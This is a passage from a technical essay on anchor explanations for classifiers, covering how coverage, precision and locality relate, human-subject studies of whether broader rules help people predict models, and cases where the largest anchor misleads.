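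These results give users a practical reason to want large anchors, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give everyone a true but narrow explanation. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't recommend maximising local mass. A region that contains only $x$ has no loss but just repeats the prediction, and if the region contained every input, $g_x$ could replace the original classifier. The two authors write that it is "unclear what an ideal local mass is", and treat local mass as a property of an explanation rather than a score. Passing the audit would be necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the classifier closely and still mislead people in other ways.

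### Three spheres

Accuracy can force an explanation to be tiny even when the classifier is easy to describe. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with $d$ features in which all inputs lie on three concentric spheres, a third of them on each. The classifier gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer spheres. Take any point on the outer sphere and explain its label with a ball that contains the point and a linear classifier inside the ball. Then the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most

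$$3^{1-d}.$$

With five features, the minimum the proof assumes, this mass is one input in 81. With ten it is one in 19,683, and with 20 it is one in 1.2 billion.

The spheres are very close together. With ten features, the outer radius exceeds the middle one by less than three parts in a million. Each point on the middle sphere can be paired with the point directly outside it on the outer sphere. The two points have opposite labels, so a linear classifier gets both right only if its flat boundary passes between them. The spheres curve away from any flat boundary, so in a large ball the boundary separates at most a third of the pairs. The classifier mislabels at least one point in each remaining pair, and therefore at least a third of all the paired points. The same argument works for the middle and inner spheres. One of these two sets of pairs makes up at least half of the data in the ball,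 so the loss is at least 1/6.

The theorem also applies to ball-shaped anchors, because a linear classifier whose boundary lies outside the data gives all the data the same label. On these data, any ball-shaped anchor for a point on the outer sphere with precision above 5/6 has a probability coverage of at most $3^{1-d}$. Its radius can still be as large as we like, because the version of the classifier used in the proof gives everything beyond the outer sphere the same label as the sphere itself. A ball of any size can therefore rest against the outside of the sphere and contain the point. By Mullins's 2019 definition, the coverage at that point is infinite. An applicant there could receive an enormous anchor that applied to almost nobody else, and other applicants could hardly ever check it.

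The example is contrived, since real data rarely lie on surfaces this close together. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an argument but no measurements. Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature, often produce a map of the important pixels in one photograph. The map is so specific that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg doubt the linear classifier behind it would work on another photograph. They add that similar examples can force box-shaped anchors to be tiny too.

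### When anchors overlap

Locality is a crude guide because it depends only on the narrowest explanation. If one applicant in a million has a tiny anchor and everyone else has a wide one, the locality is tiny, but an auditor loses almost nothing by ignoring that applicant.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, give a finer account. They attach a neighbourhood to every input and ask how well we can learn the average label in each neighbourhood from a random sample of labelled inputs. Suppose approvals count as 1 and refusals as 0. If an approved applicant's neighbourhood is the region of her anchor, the average label is the anchor's precision. Their method uses the average of the labels it has seen in the neighbourhood, and falls back on a standard learning algorithm if it has seen none. After $m$ inputs, its expected squared error for a neighbourhood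 with coverage of at least $\lambda$ is at most

$$\frac{7}{2m\lambda}.$$

We need $350/\lambda$ inputs to bring this bound down to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. That is about 730 inputs for an anchor that covers 48% of applicants, and 437,500 for one that covers 0.08%.

For the whole population, the difficulty depends on $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of inputs in which none lies in another's neighbourhood. Bressan and colleagues prove that the share of inputs whose neighbourhoods have coverage of at most $\lambda$ is at most $2\lambda\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10, at most 2% of people can have anchors that cover 0.1% of inputs or less. An auditor who assumes nothing about the classifier can learn the averages for every possible population if and only if $\alpha$ is finite. They see this as support for the earlier negative result, because a method that produces many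 tiny, separate regions has a large $\alpha$.

An auditor who knows something about the classifier needs two other numbers to be finite. The first is the size of the largest independent set that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. The second is the size of the largest independent set in which every input has someone with the opposite label in its neighbourhood. The second number can be infinite even if the auditor knows the classifier exactly, in which case the averages still can't be learned for every population. An anchor's precision depends on how often each kind of person applies, so nobody can calculate it from the lender's code alone unless the anchor is perfect.

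### What can a reader rule out?

Suppose the applicant trusts her explanation completely. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Günther and colleagues ask what she can conclude from it about other inputs. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the classifiers she considers possible that agree with her prediction, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be the classifiers in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ for which the explanation is also true.

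Almost any explanation rules out some classifier, so Günther and colleagues require more. Draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining classifiers could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size, the list can get shorter:

$$P_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

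Here $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the list for the classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$. If the list stays the same for practically every sample of every size, she can't be certain of anything about a finite group of other people beyond what she already knew from her own result.

For example, a lender decides on income alone, and incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. The lender approves an applicant who earns $70,000. Her anchor is "income at least $40,000", with a precision of 0.95, so the lender refuses 5% of the incomes inside the anchor, or $3,000 of its $60,000 range.

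If she knows that the classifier uses a single cut-off, this leaves two possibilities. The lender refuses either people who earn less than $43,000 or people who earn more than $97,000. In both cases, anyone who earns between those amounts gets the loan.

If the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, she can't be certain about the decision for anyone else. For any finite list of other people who earn at least $40,000, some tree refuses all of them and still makes her anchor true. The tree refuses a narrow band of incomes around each person, with all the bands together covering less than $3,000, and then refuses enough other incomes to bring the total to $3,000. A deep enough tree has the branches to do this for any list.

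Günther and colleagues prove that this holds in general, assuming that the inputs have a positive density, so every part of the feature space has some probability. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 is uninformative whatever its coverage, even if it covers 90% of applicants with a precision of 0.999. The explanation rules out some classifiers, such as one that approves everyone, but it doesn't rule out any pattern of labels on a finite sample.

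Anchors are informative at any precision for trees with a known maximum depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, the regions where it gives a single output. In some samples, the labels alternate so often that the tree needs every leaf to fit them. No leaves are then left to adjust the precision inside the anchor, so some combinations of labels become impossible. But the applicant has to know the depth limit, so a lender would have to state it along with the anchor.

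An anchor can be useful without giving certainty, which is a strict standard. In the one-feature example, the chance that the lender refuses all of ten random applicants from inside the anchor is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The applicant can't rule this out, but she can safely assume it won't happen. So for predicting random applicants, a precise anchor is far more useful than the word "uninformative" suggests, and a larger one is useful more often. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning from high probabilities to future work.

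The strict standard matters more when she has a particular person in mind, such as her brother, rather than a random applicant. If he is 25 and earns $50,000, the original lender refuses him, even though "income at least $40,000" has a precision of 0.93.

Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because any finite number of imperfect anchors remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth if the anchors don't overlap. Overlapping anchors can do better. Suppose that, at another lender, incomes are spread evenly up to $100,000, and "income at least $40,000" has a precision of 0.90 while "income at least $50,000" has a precision of 0.88. The refused incomes then take up $6,000 of the range in each anchor. Since the narrower anchor lies within the wider one, practically all the refusals are above $50,000, and the range from $40,000 to $50,000 is an anchor with practically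 perfect precision.

### How much is a perfect anchor worth?

A perfect anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the label of any sampled input that falls inside. Any coverage above zero is enough for this, which is why coverage doesn't appear in the theorem. But with a coverage of $q$, the probability that at least one of $n$ random inputs falls inside is

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

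and if none does, the reader has learned nothing about that sample.

| Coverage of a perfect anchor | Chance that at least one of 100 random inputs falls inside | Average number inside | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of one inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Almost 1 | 48 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 | 299 |
| 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3,744 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 29,956 |

Günther and colleagues leave open how to measure the amount of information. For perfect anchors, we can measure it simply by counting. A reader who allows for trees of any depth must consider $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 new inputs as approved or refused. Each input inside the anchor halves that number. If 48 fall inside, $2^{52}$ possibilities remain, and the reader is still completely uncertain about the 52 outside. On average, the anchor settles a share of the labels equal to its coverage, so the coverage of a perfect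 anchor determines how much the reader learns with certainty. If the anchor is imperfect, she needs to know something about the classifier's complexity before she can be certain of anything.

She also needs to know that the anchor is perfect, which sampling can't establish. Even after 459 successful tests in a row, its precision could still be 0.99. At that precision, a tree of unlimited depth could still produce any pattern of labels. To be certain, she needs a proof from someone who can inspect the model, such as the proofs Izza and colleagues compute for tree ensembles.

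## Do people predict a model better from broader explanations?

A reader can use a perfect anchor to predict the model's label for every input it covers, but only if they apply it correctly and don't apply it to other inputs. Only experiments with people can show how often readers do this and whether a larger anchor helps them.

### What 26 students could predict

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the four tasks used tables of records. One model predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The other two tasks used a system that answers questions about a photograph, with a different photograph in each task. In these tasks, an anchor is a set of words in the question. In an example from the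 paper, the word "What" is an anchor for the answer "dog", which the system gives even when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

For the tables, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then tried to predict its output for ten random new records. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Students who saw LIME explanations for one table saw anchors for the other. For the photographs, they predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations, and again switched methods between tasks. LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five conditions.

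The students were told to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is the share of cases in which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right. The fifth column shows the product of the two, which is approximately the share of all cases that they predicted correctly.

| Task | Explanations | Perceived coverage | Precision | Right, out of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
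|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 29.8 |
| | One LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 28.5 |
| | One anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13.0 |
| | Two LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% | 37.8 |
| | Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | None | 64% | 83% | 53% | 35.7 |
| | One LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 24.6 |
| | One anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14.4 |
| | Two LIME | 63% | 73% | 46% | 24.4 |
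| | Two anchors | 45% | 96% | 43% | 19.2 |
| Photograph 1 | None | 40% | 62% | 24% | 18.7 |
| | LIME | 72% | 58% | 41% | 8.6 |
| | Anchor | 32% | 93% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Photograph 2 | None | 31% | 68% | 21% | 13.9 |
| | LIME | 54% | 76% | 41% | 11.1 |
| | Anchor | 27% | 99% | 27% | 3.7 |

People predicted faster with anchors than with LIME in every comparison, and their predictions were usually more precise. The benefit was clearest on the census data. Without explanations, students felt very confident about 80% of the records but did little better than chance. After seeing one anchor, they made predictions for only 43% of the records, and all of those predictions were right. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

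However, students with LIME predicted more cases correctly overall in all six comparisons. They usually made more wrong predictions too. On the first photograph, they were wrong on about 30% of the questions, against 2% with an anchor. But with two explanations of the census model, the share of wrong predictions was about 8% for both methods, so LIME's only disadvantage there was that students took longer. Anchors are the better choice if a wrong prediction does much more harm than an "I don't know".

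### Perceived coverage and the coverage of a rule

The average anchor for the census models covers 8% to 11% of test records, depending on the model, yet students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43%. For the rearrest models, the average anchor covers 1% to 7%, and students made predictions for 25%. The anchors in the study may have covered more records than average. Students could also use the ten predictions they had seen and their own ideas about who earns a high income. Perceived coverage therefore measures the share of records a person feels confident predicting after seeing an explanation, which can be much larger than the share the rule covers, or smaller.

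Higher perceived coverage isn't always an improvement. On the census data, seeing the first anchor roughly halved students' perceived coverage, and they became more accurate because they stopped guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users, which lets us compare the coverage of the two methods. A simulated user who applied every LIME explanation to every record was right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the data and the model. They then had this user apply an explanation only when LIME's predicted probability passed a threshold, which they tuned until LIME was as precise as the anchors. On census data, these LIME explanations covered 17% to 22% of records, about twice as many as the anchors. On loan data, they covered fewer than the anchors. So real students who used anchors on the census data were probably precise because it was clear when each anchor applied, not because the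 anchors covered many records.

None of the conditions compared a wide anchor with a narrow one. The closest comparison is between one anchor and two, since two rules together usually cover more than one does. With the second anchor, perceived coverage rose by about 20 percentage points on both datasets, while precision fell from 100% to 87% on the census data and from 98% to 96% on the rearrest data. But students also had more to read with the second anchor, and they had practiced more by then.

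### When people must predict every case

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared Anchors, LIME and three other methods on film reviews and census data, using 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. They removed the "I don't know" option, partly so that the results wouldn't favour "overly niche explanations". Participants therefore couldn't skip cases that a narrow anchor didn't cover.

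Hase and Bansal's forward test measured how well people predict the model on new inputs. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 others. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

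Anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on film reviews and 5.0 on census data, but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by 11.3 points on census data, which was significant, but by only 1.0 on reviews.

Simple arithmetic shows why a single anchor could hardly do well here. Participants were already right about 71% of the time on census data. If that also holds inside a perfect anchor with coverage $q$, then using the anchor correctly raises overall accuracy by

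$$0.29\,q.$$

An anchor that covers 10% of cases adds 3 points, and one that covers 48% adds 14. The margin of error for Anchors on census data was 8.6 points either way, so the experiment could have missed the first effect but probably not the second. In the forward test, people saw 16 anchors, which together would cover more cases than one. But Hase and Bansal didn't choose those examples to cover as many inputs as possible, and they note that Anchors and LIME might do better with examples chosen that way. Participants also had to predict from memory, without looking back at the explanations.

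A different problem arises in the counterfactual test, where the altered sentence may not contain the anchor. The anchor then gives no guarantee about how the model will classify that sentence. For example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, so the anchor no longer applied, and the model classified the sentence as negative.

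Coverage could greatly affect accuracy in this test, where half of the altered inputs kept their label. Suppose a reader guesses "same label" whenever a perfect anchor still applies and "different label" otherwise. If the anchor still applies to a share $s$ of the altered inputs that keep their label, the reader is right with probability $0.5 + 0.5s$, which is 60% when $s$ is 0.2 and 90% when it is 0.8. Hase and Bansal didn't break down their results by coverage, so we don't know whether people used anchors this way. Over both kinds of data, anchors raised accuracy in this test by 5.7 points, but the increase wasn't significant.

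### Newer studies of rules

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 340 participants predicted the output of a neural network that judged either the quality of wines or whether mushrooms were edible. Some saw a small decision tree that approximated the network, some a list of feature weights, and some a mixture. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part.

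Trees helped while people could see them. Accuracy on mushrooms was 79% with the tree visible and 64% without it, and on wine it was 75% and 64%. People who learned from weights did about as well whether or not they could see them. When participants had to change one feature of a wine to alter the prediction, the weights group succeeded 44% of the time and the tree group 27%.

The experiment also varied the size of the trees. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. A full tree with two levels of questions has four rules. One with three levels has eight, each with one more condition, and they cover half as many inputs on average. Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied complexity for both trees and weights and found that it had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about coverage, because rule length changed along with breadth, and because every tree covers all inputs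 however narrow its rules are. A person using a tree therefore always has a rule to apply, which is usually not the case with a single anchor.

A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that varied coverage alone. Researchers still take the value of coverage for granted. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), on language models that look up documents before answering, recommends that a rule apply to as many inputs as possible "for maximum explanatory power".

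The missing experiment would be easy to run with the lender's classifier. One group could see the rule "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" and another "income at least $70,000, age at least 45". Both rules have two conditions and perfect precision, and both apply to the 45-year-old on $70,000, but the first covers 48% of applicants and the second 15%. Both groups would predict the classifier's decisions for the same random applicants. If people apply the rules correctly, the group with the broader rule should predict more accurately. The experiment would show whether people do apply them correctly, and whether the group with the narrower rule makes up the difference by guessing correctly about applicants its rule doesn't cover.

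Such a test should also measure how well people predict a model separately from how much they trust it. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

### Do people prefer explanations that account for more?

Izza and colleagues expect people to find the most general explanation the most sensible. Psychologists have studied a similar question, mostly with explanations of symptoms and everyday events. Lombrozo (2016) concludes in a review that children and adults favour broad, simple explanations.

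In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of a virus, glandular fever and a lack of exercise, each of which accounts for one symptom. Pregnancy is also the simpler explanation, since it is one cause instead of three, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

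All of Cheryl's symptoms were known, but a wide anchor mostly makes predictions about people the reader has never met. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) studied explanations with such unverified predictions, which they call latent scope. In their first experiment, one spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. When asked for the most satisfying explanation in problems like this, the 30 participants gave the narrower spell in 72% of answers and the broader one in 7%.

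Participants still chose the narrower spell 80% of the time when both spells were equally common and they had to pick the likelier one. The preference was weaker for ten odd events from everyday life, where people chose the narrow explanation 64% of the time. For a man who dyed his hair black and then shaved his head, "he discovered lice" is a narrow explanation and "he is going through a mid-life crisis" is a broad one.

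Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, challenged these results in six experiments with 2,200 participants. In one scenario, half the members of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. The odds that he is a hunter are

$$\frac{P(\text{hunter} \mid \text{spear})}{P(\text{fisherman} \mid \text{spear})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

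so both answers are equally likely. When people had to choose one, 80% chose "hunter". When they could mark "both equally likely" on a scale, 74% did so and only 24% leaned towards "hunter".

Some of that 24% reasoned sensibly that they would have noticed a net. Stephan replaced the spear with a feathered headdress and the net with a gold molar, which is easy to miss. After this change, nobody using the scale favoured the hunter. Stephan also points out that a spell with fewer symptoms may be more "satisfying" simply because it is better news for the victim.

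Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* with two experiments in which people wrote their own answers. Participants favoured the narrow explanation in 55% of answers when asked for the most satisfying explanation and in 62% when asked for the most likely one. About a third of answers favoured neither. The paper also lists 44 studies, most of which found a preference for narrow explanations. The new experiments answer the objection about forced choices, but the researchers didn't tell participants why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so participants could still have assumed those symptoms were absent. The preference seems real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

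### From spells to anchors

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Argument Scope in Inductive Reasoning*, studied generalisations, which are closer to the case of anchors. They told people that rainbow trout and brown trout have a certain enzyme, then asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that fish in general have it.

| Added information about clownfish | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They have the enzyme | 6.84 |
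| None | 5.81 |
| Results not back from the lab | 5.29 |
| They don't have the enzyme | 2.91 |

Mentioning an unchecked case made people slightly less confident in the generalisation, even though they knew why the result was missing. A counterexample lowered their confidence almost three times as much as a confirmation raised it.

If people treat anchors the same way, they could find a wide anchor less convincing than a narrow one, because it makes more predictions that they haven't checked. A reader who hears about other applicants' results will also usually come across an exception to the wide anchor first, even if both anchors are equally reliable where they apply. With a precision of 0.95, an anchor that covers 48% of applicants is wrong about one in 42 of all applicants, while one that covers 1% is wrong about one in 2,000.

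The comparison is limited because the man with the spear is either a hunter or a fisherman, so only one of those explanations can be true, while two anchors for the same applicant can both be true. A reader who trusts the anchors' stated precision has no reason to doubt the wider one because some of its predictions are unchecked. These experiments also measured what people find likely or satisfying, not how well they predict a model, and an explanation can satisfy people without helping them predict. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better from explanations they rated more highly on a scale from 1 to 7.

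## When is the largest anchor not the best explanation?

No experiment has shown whether people learn more from broader explanations. But we can construct cases in which the largest anchor is clearly the wrong one to give, or in which its size means little.

### When every input gets the same label

If a lender approves everyone, a ball of any size is an anchor for any applicant. Mullins notes in the 2019 paper that this classifier has infinite coverage at every point, the same as the refined linear classifier. The theorem about the most explainable classifier therefore has to exclude classifiers with only one label.

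A defender of coverage can reply that "the lender approves everyone" is a good explanation, because nothing about the applicant affected the decision and the rule with no conditions correctly shows this.

The largest anchor may not be the best explanation when a classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label. The empty rule, which has no conditions, can then be the largest anchor even though the classifier does check something. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compared Anchors with methods that guarantee the label for every possible input. The anchors averaged 0.19 conditions on credit card data and 0.16 on images of handwritten digits. Since every non-empty anchor has at least one condition, at least 81% of the anchors on the first dataset and 84% on the second must have been empty.

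This problem affects only the common label, though. If a bank's classifier flags one card payment in 200 as fraud, the empty rule has a precision of 0.995 for an ordinary payment but only 0.005 for a flagged one, so the anchor for a flagged payment needs at least one condition. Few customers ask why an ordinary payment went through, and an analyst who wants to know can set the precision threshold above 0.995.

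### Where there are no data

Suppose a classifier with one feature, trained only on inputs between -1 and 2, gives label A to inputs between 0 and 1 and label B to all others. The largest interval around 0.5 where every input gets label A has a radius of 0.5, so the coverage is 0.5. At 100, the coverage is infinite, because the interval can start just above 1 and extend upward without limit. If coverage measures the strength of an explanation, the explanation at 100 is among the strongest, even though 100 is far from all the training data.

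Common neural networks behave in a similar way, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. It divides the feature space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for every label is a linear function of the features plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity. If we take an input $x$ and multiply all its features by a growing number $\alpha$, we eventually enter one of these outer regions and stay there. The gap between the highest score and the others then keeps growing, so for almost any $x$ there is a label $k$ with

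$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

Here $f_r$ is the score for label $r$, and the fraction is the network's confidence in label $k$. The proof requires a condition on the network that ordinary training is very unlikely to violate.

Anchors can also become very large far from the training data. In a wedge-shaped label region, coverage grows in proportion to the distance from the corner. In the quarter-plane, for instance, it is 3.41 at (1, 1) and 341 at (100, 100). An analyst can't screen out such inputs by looking for low confidence, and Hein and colleagues point out that letting the classifier reject doubtful inputs doesn't help either. Their theorem requires unbounded features, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

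Probability coverage solves part of the problem. The anchor "between 50 and 150" contains no training data, so its coverage is zero. But the input 100 also meets the rule "above 1". If the training inputs are spread evenly, this rule covers a third of them, as many as "between 0 and 1" does, and its precision is perfect. The training inputs above 1 all lie between 1 and 2, so they provide little evidence about whether label B makes sense at 100.

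A better remedy is to limit anchors to inputs that can occur. If those inputs run from -1 to 2, the input 100 gets no anchor, which seems right. Cooper and Amgoud do something similar by removing impossible inputs before they look for explanations. Removing them can also shorten explanations. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if either of two features is "yes". To guarantee a "no", an explanation normally has to state that both features are "no". But if the first feature is never "yes" when the second is "no", the explanation only has to state that the second is "no".

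The analyst has to decide which inputs are possible, and that decision can change which explanation is most general. Cooper and Amgoud show that one explanation can cover everything another covers within a small set of inputs but not within a larger set.

### A wide anchor for a bad classifier

A linear classifier that predicted loan repayment from shoe size would have infinite coverage everywhere once we removed its boundary. Mullins accepts that we can't tell from coverage whether a classifier has learned correctly, and refers to a concern raised by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*.

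Laugel and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which name a similar input that gets a different label, as in "you would have got the loan if you had earned $40,000". They worry that this input may lie in a region where the training data doesn't support the classifier's label. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the classifier's label changing along the way.

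One study measured the risk of unjustified counterfactuals, which are points that the classifier assigns to another class but that aren't connected to any training example of that class. For each test input, it drew a ball that reached the nearest correctly labelled training example of another class. It sampled many points inside the ball, grouped the ones with that other label into clusters of close neighbours, and searched outwards for training examples connected to each cluster. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, an average of 27% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

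Actual explanation methods did better than you would expect from these figures. Laugel and colleagues tested three of them on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the methods' counterfactuals were justified, and on the rearrest data at least 94% were.

A large anchor gives some protection against unsupported pockets. The straight line between any two points in a ball stays inside the ball, so if a perfect ball-shaped anchor contains one correctly labelled training example, every input in the anchor is connected to that example and would count as justified. A larger anchor is more likely to contain such an example, at least where there are data.

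But this protection is weak. The input 100 in the earlier example is connected to training inputs between 1 and 2, so it passes the test despite being far from all of them. The narrow band of approved incomes that the overfitted tree learned from a single borrower also passes, because it contains that borrower's income.

According to Laugel and colleagues, logistic regression and classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training example never have unjustified counterfactuals. Logistic regression is linear and has infinite coverage away from its boundary, but the coverage of a nearest-neighbour classifier can be tiny because a single mislabelled example gets a small region of its own. We can therefore infer little about coverage from the absence of unjustified counterfactuals, and neither that absence nor large coverage shows that a classifier has learned the right thing.

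The best defence of coverage here is that an anchor is meant to describe the classifier, and an accurate description of a bad classifier helps people discover that it is bad. One anchor Ribeiro and colleagues found for their rearrest model predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior convictions whose crime wasn't against property. They conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair. An anchor that applied to only one prisoner would have been much weaker evidence of a pattern.

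### Size bought with errors

One anchor might cover 10% of applicants with perfect precision, and another 30% with a precision of 0.95. Both meet the usual threshold, so the larger one is chosen. Out of 1,000 applicants, the smaller anchor lets a reader predict 100 results, all correctly, while the larger lets them predict 300, with 285 right and 15 wrong. Many people would reasonably prefer the larger anchor for predicting the results of random applicants.

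The precision doesn't show where the 15 errors are. Suppose incomes are spread evenly up to $100,000, and the lender approves everyone who earns at least $70,000 except those between $80,000 and $81,500. For an applicant who earns $79,900, the two anchors we have just compared are the perfect anchor, "income $70,000 to $80,000", and the largest anchor, "income at least $70,000". If she hears only the larger one, she will think that a $500 pay rise can't hurt her application, when the lender would then reject her.

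In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) tested for such nearby errors in networks that judge the sentiment of short texts. They kept the words in an anchor fixed and allowed small changes to all the others. The networks represent each word as a list of numbers, with related words close together, so a small change meant moving a word anywhere inside a box around its nearest neighbours. Verification software then determined whether any combination of these changes would alter the label.

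| Texts | Network | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fully connected | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 0.995 | 0% |
| Tweets | Fully connected | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Tweets | Convolutional | 0.971 | 5.4% |

This is a severe test, because most points in a box don't correspond to any real word. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never designed to pass it. Still, the results show that an anchor with very high average precision can be wrong close to the input it explains. La Malfa and colleagues can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it pass, although these words may reduce its coverage.

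Errors also let anchors contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unlikely that two anchors with different predictions would apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments with three datasets and four types of model, and found overlapping anchors with opposite predictions in all 12 combinations.

If two anchors predict different labels, at least one of them is wrong about any input they both cover, because each input has only one label. If each anchor covers 30% of inputs with a precision of 0.95, they can overlap on up to 3% of all inputs. If each covers 10%, the limit is 1%. Wider anchors with the same precision can therefore contradict each other on more inputs, unless that precision is perfect, in which case they can't overlap.

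Tolerating some errors has advantages. Mullins suggests in the 2023 paper that a user may prefer an imperfect rule when the classifier is complex, perhaps because it is overfitted. A perfect rule might have to be very narrow to avoid every accidental exception. If readers know nothing about the classifier's complexity, they can't be certain that an imperfect rule holds for any particular person, but they can look at the rule's known failures. The software that Seldon's manual describes returns inputs that meet the anchor but get a different label. An analyst could show the applicant the exception closest to her case, although the returned sample may not include it.

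### An input at the edge of its anchor

A 45-year-old who earns $40,100 meets the rule "income at least $40,000, age at least 30". The rule's coverage is 0.48, the same as for the 45-year-old who earns $70,000, but the one who earns $40,100 would lose the loan if she earned $200 less. Large coverage therefore doesn't indicate that the decision boundary is far away, although a long anchor with small coverage may indicate that it is nearby, according to Seldon's manual.

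Balls have the same weakness when they needn't be centred on the input. The obvious fix is to require the input to be at the centre, but this shrinks the anchor to the distance from the boundary and throws away everything coverage was meant to add. We could compromise by requiring only a minimum distance $m$ between the input and the edge of its anchor. For the point (1, 1) in the quarter-plane, the largest disc then has radius

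$$r = \frac{\sqrt{2}-m}{\sqrt{2}-1} \qquad (0 < m \le 1).$$

With a margin of 0.5, the disc's radius is 2.21. With a margin of 1, the radius is 1 and the disc is centred on the point. Without a margin, this point has no largest anchor, but even a tiny margin gives it one. However, the margin is a distance, so it depends on how we scale the features.

When an anchor is a box, readers can work out the margin themselves. The applicant who earns $40,100 can see that she is $100 above the limit. The objection is therefore stronger against using coverage as a score than against giving people large boxes.

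Some inputs are so close to a decision boundary that their anchors need many conditions and cover few other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that LIME's list of feature weights may offer more insight in these cases, even though readers may apply those weights too widely.

### What did the person ask?

The lender refuses a 25-year-old who earns $35,000. Two perfect anchors explain this, and neither has an unnecessary condition.

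| Rule | Coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Age under 30, income under $60,000 | 0.12 | 2 |

The rule about income alone is both larger and shorter. But suppose she is about to start a job that pays $50,000 and wants to know whether to apply again. The larger rule doesn't cover her new income, and she may take it to mean that she will now get the loan. The smaller rule does cover it, so she can see that the lender would still refuse her. It also shows that the lender treats younger people differently, which she couldn't learn from the larger rule.

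Mullins acknowledges in the 2023 paper that users may prefer explanations that include features they care about. Coverage can't reflect this preference, because adding a condition to an anchor never increases its coverage. La Malfa and colleagues build the preference into the search by letting the user require or forbid certain words.

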